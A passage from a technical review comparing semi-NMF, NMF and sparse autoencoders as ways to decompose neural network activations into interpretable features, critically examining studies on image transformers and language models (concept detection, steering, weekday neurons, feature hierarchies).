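Choosing the factorization to suit each network creates a different problem. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) compare pairs of image networks by testing whether one contains the other's concepts. They use NMF for ResNets, convolutional networks that end in ReLUs, and semi-NMF for vision transformers, with ten features per class for both. They then train a sparse linear regression to predict one network's coefficients from the other's activations, and score each concept by the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients.

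When both networks are ResNets or both are transformers, the method is the same for both. In their best control, they trained two ResNets on photographs of birds, some with a pink square added. The square was a clue to the species for one network and noise for the other. The second network's activations could not predict the first one's "pink square" concept (a correlation of about zero), but predicted two other concepts well.

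Comparing a ResNet with a transformer changes several things at once. Only the transformer's features can cancel one another, and the input columns are averages over the image for the ResNet but come from a single summary token for the transformer. Kondapaneni and colleagues observe that ResNets have a longer tail of concepts that are both unimportant and hard to predict from the other network's activations. This may be a property of ResNets, or it may result from NMF using some of its ten features for small local parts. They acknowledge that the reconstruction error varies between models and may explain some of their results. The error was 176 and 206 for the two ResNets and between 191 and 1,651 for the four transformers, though these figures also depend on the scale of each network's activations.

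The regression reduces the effect of using different factorizations, because it predicts from the second network's full activations, not from its extracted concepts. When a ResNet's concept of hands lifting a barbell is hard to predict from a transformer, the transformer's semi-NMF does not affect that result. But which concepts are looked for still depends on the factorization. Semi-NMF accepts non-negative data, so running it on the ResNets as well would have been a simple check.

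### How close a sparse autoencoder comes

With its non-negative codes and signed directions, the standard SAE reconstructs activations in the same form as semi-NMF, apart from the constant that it adds. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write k-means, PCA, NMF and SAEs as one optimisation problem with different constraints, and point out that a single step of NMF resembles a linear layer followed by a ReLU. For a token with activations v, one can improve the coefficients with a small step η down the slope and then set negative results to zero:

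h ← max(0, h + ηWᵀ(v − Wh)).

The first step from h = 0 gives max(0, ηWᵀv), which is the output of an SAE encoder whose weights are the decoder's, transposed and scaled by η. Semi-NMF repeats the step until the coefficients converge, while an SAE takes only one step but learns encoder weights that make the resulting coefficients good.

A learned encoder can be enough. For the features (3, 3) and (0, −2), the encoder that computes v₁/3 and (v₁ − v₂)/2 gives the exact coefficients of both tokens. But an encoder can also fail where a search would succeed. In the earlier example of three concepts and two neurons, the activations are (3, 1) for A, (1, 3) for B and (2, 2) for C. An SAE feature that is active only for C would have to be positive at (2, 2) and zero at the other two points. Because (2, 2) is halfway between them, the input to the ReLU there is the average of the inputs at A and B.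 If both are zero or below, so is their average, and the ReLU outputs zero for C as well. A search for the fewest active features would find C immediately. Barez and colleagues similarly say that the main advantage of SAEs over classical methods is speed on new data, though SAEs may not find the sparsest codes.

The remaining differences are that the SAE has more features and is trained to keep few of them active, but these are conventions more than differences in principle. A researcher can also use more features in semi-NMF or add a sparsity penalty on H, which it arguably needs because it has so many equally good solutions. In practice the SAE is much easier to enlarge, since it trains on small batches and never has to hold all of H in memory.

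Fel and colleagues compared SAEs with semi-NMF and convex NMF on four image networks. The SAEs had lower reconstruction errors for a given number of active features, but they were less stable. Fel and colleagues measured stability by pairing the features from two runs as closely as possible and averaging the cosine of the angle between partners, so identical dictionaries score 1. One popular kind of SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest codes, scored about 0.5 on the network DINOv2 when only the random seed changed. They interpreted this, as a first approximation, to mean that half the features stayed the same and half were new, but it could equally mean that every feature moved by 60 degrees.

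The evidence on semi-NMF's stability is mixed. Fel and colleagues found the classical methods more stable than SAEs, and Ding and colleagues saw very similar factors from different random starts. However, *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) lists semi-NMF as unstable, alongside ordinary SAEs. Equivalent factorizations have the same objective value, so any stability must come from the data, the starting point and the path of the updates, and it may not carry over from a few clusters to hundreds of features.

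To make SAEs more stable, Fel and colleagues apply the constraint of convex NMF. In their archetypal SAE, every decoder direction is a weighted average of data points, while a learned encoder still produces the codes. This made SAEs as stable as the classical methods. A relaxed version, whose directions can deviate slightly from the averages, reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did. Like convex NMF, the archetypal SAE presumably misses concepts whose effect never appears alone.

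### A relative of KL for signed numbers

All these methods use squared error. There are divergences that behave like KL on positive numbers and remain defined on negative ones, and Ghai, Hazan and Singer (2019), in *Exponentiated Gradient Meets Gradient Descent*, supply a natural candidate. They start from a function they call hyperbolic entropy,

φ(x) = x arcsinh(x/β) − √(x² + β²),

where β is a positive constant and arcsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large inputs and like a straight line near zero. Any smooth convex function defines a *Bregman divergence*, the gap at v between the function and its tangent at y. For φ this is

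D(v, y) = v [arcsinh(v/β) − arcsinh(y/β)] − √(v² + β²) + √(y² + β²).

As β shrinks towards zero, D approaches the generalized KL divergence for positive v and y. When β is much larger than the activations, D is close to (v − y)²/(2β), a rescaled squared error. With β = 0.1, some values are:

| Activation v | Reconstruction y | KL | D | Squared error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 3 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 1 |
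| −4 | −3 | undefined | 0.151 | 1 |
| −0.17 | 0 | undefined | 0.124 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0 | infinite | 13.6 | 16 |
| 4 | −4 | undefined | 35.1 | 64 |

D treats strong negative activations as KL treats strong positive ones. It also compares each activation with the complete reconstruction, so the features (3, 3) and (0, −2), which add up to the token (3, 1), fit it with a divergence of zero. Splitting the table into positive and negative halves penalised these features because their second entries partly cancel.

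With W fixed, fitting H is a convex problem under KL and squared error, but not under D. The curvature of D in y has the sign of β² + vy, which is negative when the reconstruction y has the opposite sign to v and |vy| exceeds β². The search for H could then get stuck in a poor local optimum, so starting from the squared-error solution would be sensible. Exchanging v and y makes the problem convex again, but the limit for small β is then the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, which penalises different errors.

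Ghai and colleagues designed the function to control how a learning algorithm updates its weights. It lets multiplicative updates handle negative weights without keeping separate positive and negative copies of each weight. No published study appears to have used it, or any other signed relative of KL, to factor neural activations.

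## Tests of semi-NMF on language models

Semi-NMF accepts activations of either sign, so researchers can apply it to current language models without the clipping that Ecco uses. The idea goes back at least to *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* by Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021). According to Barez and colleagues, Yun's team factored the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, into features of either sign with non-negative coefficients. Hidden states belong to the residual stream, so the features were directions rather than groups of neurons. Yun and colleagues used the features mainly to study how BERT handles language.

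Shafran and colleagues ran the main test of semi-NMF on MLP activations, in a paper that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. They tested its features for concept detection and concept steering.

### A hundred features from 200 sentences

Shafran and colleagues tested semi-NMF on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. They picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. These 200 sentences probably contain a few thousand tokens, whereas the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues were trained on billions. Shafran and colleagues then factored the activations of one layer at a time, with k between 100 and 400.

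They kept only the largest 1% of entries in each column of W at every training step. In Llama, this leaves about 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons in each feature. GPT-2 Small has smaller layers, so they kept 5% there, or about 154 of 3,072 neurons.

The cut shortens the list of neurons and also discourages the free mixing of features that makes plain semi-NMF unidentifiable. A mixture of two features usually needs more neurons than the limit allows, which favors keeping them separate. However, setting entries to zero can raise the squared error, so the method loses its guarantee of steady progress.

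Shafran and colleagues also compared three ways to start the fit in Llama. The fit took 1,484 iterations on average when it started from k-means clusters, 2,474 from a singular value decomposition (a close relative of PCA), and 3,325 from random values. The features scored about equally well on average in all three cases, but the three starts could still have found different features.

### Recognising a concept

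To label a feature, GPT-4o-mini read the passages where its coefficients were highest and described what they had in common. A language model then wrote five new sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For every token in these sentences, Shafran and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the feature and the layer's activations, and kept the highest value in each sentence. The detection score is

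log (average for the five matching sentences / average for the five neutral sentences).

If the averages are 0.4 and 0.2, for example, the score is log 2, or about 0.69.

With k = 100, more than 75% of the features scored above zero across the layers and models tested. A feature with a meaningless label would score above zero about half the time, so the average scores are more informative. They vary widely between layers. The table gives them for Llama, along with the effect of keeping more neurons in each feature.

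| Detection score, by layer | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 31 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% of neurons kept | 2.99 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 2.35 | 1.89 | 0.48 |
| 5% kept | 2.60 | 1.64 | 0.89 | 2.29 | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| 10% kept | 2.51 | 1.78 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 0.51 |

If the logarithm is natural, a score of 2.99 means that the feature is about 20 times as similar to the matching sentences as to the neutral ones, and a score of 0.48 means it is 1.6 times as similar. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer does well because attention has not yet mixed concepts much. Many of its features may also represent particular words, which are easy to detect. One of their example features from Llama responds to forms of the word "resonate", although others are broader, such as one for historical documents and carvings.

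Raising k from 100 towards 400 improved the scores in most layers. It lowered them in layer 12 of Gemma, perhaps because the factorization had more features than there were distinct concepts.

The detection score uses only W. Unlike a token's coefficient in H, its cosine similarity to a feature does not depend on which other features are available to explain its activations. The test therefore supports the claim that the features are directions that track concepts, but it provides little evidence about whether the coefficients correctly describe how those features combine in each token's activations.

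### Steering the text

For the causal test, Shafran and colleagues had Llama and Gemma continue the words "I think that" while they amplified one feature. The same amount of amplification can have very different effects in different layers, so they adjusted it until the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention reached each of seven target values. They also repeated this with the feature subtracted instead of added. They generated eight continuations for each combination of target value and sign, which gave 112 texts per feature.

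GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the feature's label and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is zero if either rating is zero. Each feature received the score of its best combination of strength and sign. The averages for Llama were:

| Combined steering score, by layer | 0 | 8 | 16 | 23 | 31 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
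| 1% of neurons kept | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% kept | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10% kept | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The maximum score is 2, so the average feature steers the model rather weakly even at its best setting. Layer 0 has the highest detection score but the lowest steering score. Its features pushed the text towards their labels, but changes that early in the network spread through all the later layers and tended to make the text incoherent.

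Keeping only 1% of the neurons gave the best steering in every layer, which suggests that the smaller entries of W mostly add noise. Shafran and colleagues describe 1% as the best setting for detection too, but keeping 10% scored higher in four of the six layers, and most of the differences are small compared with the variation between features. They did not test semi-NMF with all the neurons kept, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from non-negative coefficients and how much from restricting each feature to a few neurons.

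Another complication is that the labels differed between early and later layers. In early layers, the label described the text on which a feature was active, as in the detection test. In later layers, Shafran and colleagues multiplied the feature by the MLP's output matrix, found the tokens that the resulting vector most promotes or suppresses, and had a language model summarise them. They did this for every method, following earlier evidence that such labels describe later layers better. But it makes the later-layer test partly circular, since the label already describes the feature's effect on output tokens. A feature that responds to text about cooking but promotes words about music could pass both tests under two different labels. Bricken and colleagues' second criterion, that a feature's effect should match the description of when it is active, therefore remains untested in those layers.

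### How fair is the comparison with SAEs?

In every layer tested, semi-NMF steered better than both the public SAEs and the SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that averages the model's representations of 72 sentences about a concept and subtracts the average for 72 neutral sentences. In concept detection, semi-NMF did about as well as the public SAEs or better, and it did better than the team's own SAEs.

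The SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained themselves had 100 features and used the same 200 sentences, matching semi-NMF in size and data. However, SAEs normally have many more features and train on far more text. Shafran and colleagues report that training was unstable at this size, because weak sparsity penalties gave features that were active too often and strong ones left many features that were never active. To address this, they trained 252 SAEs and compared 2,520 saved versions. The result is good evidence that semi-NMF is the better choice for a very small data set, but it does not show how the methods compare when the SAE is trained on enough data.

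The public SAEs, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, had plenty of training data. For the steering test, Shafran and colleagues drew 100 features at random from each and compared them with all 100 semi-NMF features. These SAEs were trained to reconstruct the MLP's output rather than its activations. This difference is not a serious problem for steering, because multiplying a semi-NMF feature by the output matrix also gives a vector in the residual stream. The detection scores are harder to compare, because they use cosine similarities from two different spaces, and unrelated tokens may be more similar in one than in the other.

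A bigger problem is that the semi-NMF features come from 200 sentences that a language model wrote to exemplify nameable concepts. A random feature from a public SAE could represent anything in a huge body of ordinary text, including formatting or a fragment of code, and those would be hard to express fluently after "I think that". A fairer test would fit semi-NMF to ordinary text, or choose SAE features that are active on the same 200 sentences.

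GPT-4o-mini wrote the original sentences, labelled features and rated the steered text, so any quirk in how it handles a concept could have affected all three steps. Shafran and colleagues compared its ratings with human ratings on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8. This supports the ratings, but people did not check the labels or the test sentences in the same way.

Even a fair win over SAEs might not mean much for steering, because SAEs are not an especially strong baseline there. Barez and colleagues report that supervised methods often outperform SAEs at both steering and detection when labelled data is available, so the comparison with difference-in-means is more impressive than the one with SAEs. The public SAEs still have some value. Bağcı and colleagues tested an SAE from a newer Gemma Scope release on a small Gemma 3 model by asking a language model to spot the one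 passage out of five that did not activate a feature. It succeeded 29.1% of the time for the SAE's features and 20.3% for the coordinates of the MLP output, compared with about 20% for guessing.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether SAEs beat random baselines. The tests of semi-NMF do not yet include such a comparison. One could build a random feature by giving random weights to 143 randomly chosen neurons, label it from the tokens it matches best, and run it through the same detection and steering tests. Even a random feature would sometimes steer towards its label, because there are 14 combinations of strength and sign to choose from. Its score would show how much of semi-NMF's score of 0.45 is due to luck.

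Simpler factorizations would be useful baselines too. Shafran and colleagues left out PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components, because both had done worse than SAEs in earlier causal tests. But Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and Han in which ICA performed about as well as SAEs. A version of PCA or k-means with the same 1% cut would be especially informative because it would separate the effect of non-negative coefficients from that of small neuron groups.

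### The neurons for Tuesday

Shafran and colleagues then looked at how related features share neurons. They fitted semi-NMF to sentences about units of time and compared the neurons with the largest weights in the features for the seven days of the week. All seven features shared a core set of neurons. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other, as did the five working days, and each day also had some neurons of its own.

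They tested these groups in GPT-2 Large by amplifying one group at a time after the words "I think that". The table shows how amplifying each of four groups changed the logit of each day's name. A logit is a token's score before the model converts the scores to probabilities, and raising it by 1 multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7.

| Neurons amplified | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
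|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared by all days | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The shared neurons raise the logits of all seven days by a similar amount. The neurons exclusive to one day raise that day's logit in all seven cases, by between 0.5 and 4.5, and lower the logits of other days in 40 of 42 cases. Both exceptions involve adjacent days, as Thursday's neurons slightly raise Wednesday's logit and Saturday's raise Sunday's.

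Tuesday's neurons work almost entirely by suppression. If their effect added to that of the shared neurons, which the experiment did not test, Tuesday's logit would rise by 5.7 + 0.5 = 6.2, and that of Friday, its closest rival, by 6.0 − 2.4 = 3.6. The difference of 2.6 would multiply the odds of "Tuesday" against "Friday" by about 13. If Tuesday's neurons did not suppress Friday, the difference would be only 0.2, which would multiply the odds by 1.2.

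This is the most convincing part of the paper, because the interventions largely confirmed the factorization's predictions about which neurons would matter for which day. However, the test covers only one prompt and one family of concepts, and the table doesn't include a random group of neurons for comparison.

### Is the decomposition additive?

Shafran and colleagues call their decomposition parts-based and conclude from the steering results that the MLP works through additive updates made of interpretable neuron groups. This seems to conflict with how Tuesday's neurons suppress other weekdays, since they remove part of what the shared neurons add to "Monday".

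The conflict disappears if additivity refers only to the activations. The non-negative coefficients describe how the features combine to reconstruct V. They don't determine whether a feature promotes or suppresses a token in the output, because even a single neuron's vector can raise some tokens' logits and lower others. Even plain NMF on a ReLU layer, with no negative numbers in W or H, could find a group of neurons that suppresses "Monday".

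But this also makes the claim weaker than it sounds, because an MLP layer's output is by definition a sum of one vector per neuron, so it is additive however a researcher groups the neurons. Semi-NMF features can also cancel at individual neurons and again in the output, where the neurons' vectors can point in opposite directions. The weekday features are therefore parts in the sense that the model reuses them, but much of the difference between one day and another comes from subtraction.

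The steering test departs further from the decomposition by trying each feature with both signs. The factorization never subtracts a feature, because H is non-negative. If a feature steers towards its label only when subtracted, the test has pushed the layer in a direction that the factorization never uses. Shafran and colleagues reasonably included the reversed features because some features might suppress a concept instead of promoting it. However, they report only the score for the better sign. Separate scores would show how often the features promote what their labels describe.

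### Broad features and narrow ones

To find hierarchies, Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to W itself, which groups the original features into fewer, broader ones. In GPT-2 Small, repeating this step merged individual days into groups such as the weekend, and then into "day of week". The reverse happens when researchers enlarge an SAE, and one broad feature splits into several narrow ones. Shared neurons offer an explanation for this splitting that does not depend on how SAEs are trained.

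A larger test used 873 sentences about objects and their parts or members, with 500 narrow features and 200 broad ones. For each broad feature with at least two narrow ones under it, Shafran and colleagues collected the ten tokens that each narrow feature promoted most, then counted how many were among the broad feature's top 50. The overlap was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% when they paired broad features with random narrow ones. The narrow features promoted almost entirely different tokens from one another.

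They take this as strong evidence that the hierarchies belong to the model and are not artefacts of the method, but this overstates the result because the method builds each broad feature as a weighted combination of narrow ones. Adding the neuron patterns for "tyre" and "engine" gives a pattern that promotes some of the tokens of both, whether or not the model has a concept of "car". The random pairings don't control for this. A better control would combine randomly chosen narrow features into an artificial broad one and measure the same overlap.

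### Thousands of features

Shafran and colleagues used at most 500 features and left larger factorizations to future work. Bağcı and colleagues ran a much larger test on image transformers, with semi-NMF as a baseline for their own method, DUNE. DUNE splits each neuron into subunits that add up exactly to the original. They gave semi-NMF 6,144 features for a layer with 768 dimensions and added a penalty to keep the coefficients sparse. The table shows some of their results for the network DINOv2.

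| Method | Judges' preference | Coherence | Predictability | Variance explained | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original units | 42.8 | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100 | 84.3 |
| Semi-NMF | 78.1 | 51.2 | 25.7 | 57.2 | 78.3 |
| TopK SAE | 47.4 | 47.6 | 26.7 | 88.6 | 82.2 |
| Archetypal SAE | 55.8 | 51.6 | 33.0 | 84.8 | 81.3 |
| DUNE | 66.9 | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100 | 84.3 |

All figures are percentages. For the judges' preference, three vision-language models compared two sets of images, each strongly activating a feature from a different method, and chose the more coherent set. Coherence measures how similar such images are to one another according to DINOv2 itself, and predictability measures how well a single concept predicts a feature's activation on new images. Accuracy is the share of images the network classifies correctly using the reconstructed activations.

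The judges preferred semi-NMF to all eleven alternatives, including several other SAEs. However, its reconstruction lost over 40% of the variance and lowered accuracy by six percentage points. The sparsity penalty and the smaller sample of data probably caused these losses. The non-negative coefficients did not, since semi-NMF with so many features could fit the activations exactly.

Semi-NMF did not rank as highly on a second network, an image transformer trained on ImageNet-21k. It won 46.6% of the judges' comparisons, eighth out of twelve, and its predictability score was 14.6, compared with 34.1 for the TopK SAE. The measures disagree even within DINOv2. Semi-NMF scored 55.9, below the original units' 59.9, on an additional measure of how similar the top images are according to another network (CLIP). Such disagreements make the question in the title of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks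 Reliable?* (2026) a reasonable one.

Bağcı and colleagues also fitted each method three times and measured stability with Fel and colleagues' matching score. Semi-NMF's features had an average similarity of 77.3%, compared with 81.2% for the TopK SAE, 58.9% for its BatchTopK variant and 86.9% for the archetypal SAE. Although they list semi-NMF as unstable, it was more stable than most of the SAEs they tested. With a similarity of 77%, a researcher could still label many features differently after a new run.

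The experiment also shows that holding all of H in memory quickly becomes a problem. With 6,144 features and 400,000 tokens, H contains about 2.5 billion numbers, or 10 gigabytes at standard precision. Bağcı and colleagues could not use more tokens than this, while the SAEs could train on about six times as many. This obstacle is not fundamental, as methods for fitting similar factorizations in small batches have existed since at least 2010.

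When Bağcı and colleagues moved on to language models, they compared DUNE with SAEs and transcoders but not with semi-NMF. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that semi-NMF can compete with SAEs in small evaluations, but that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. The survey's authors include Shafran and Geva, who ran the main test.
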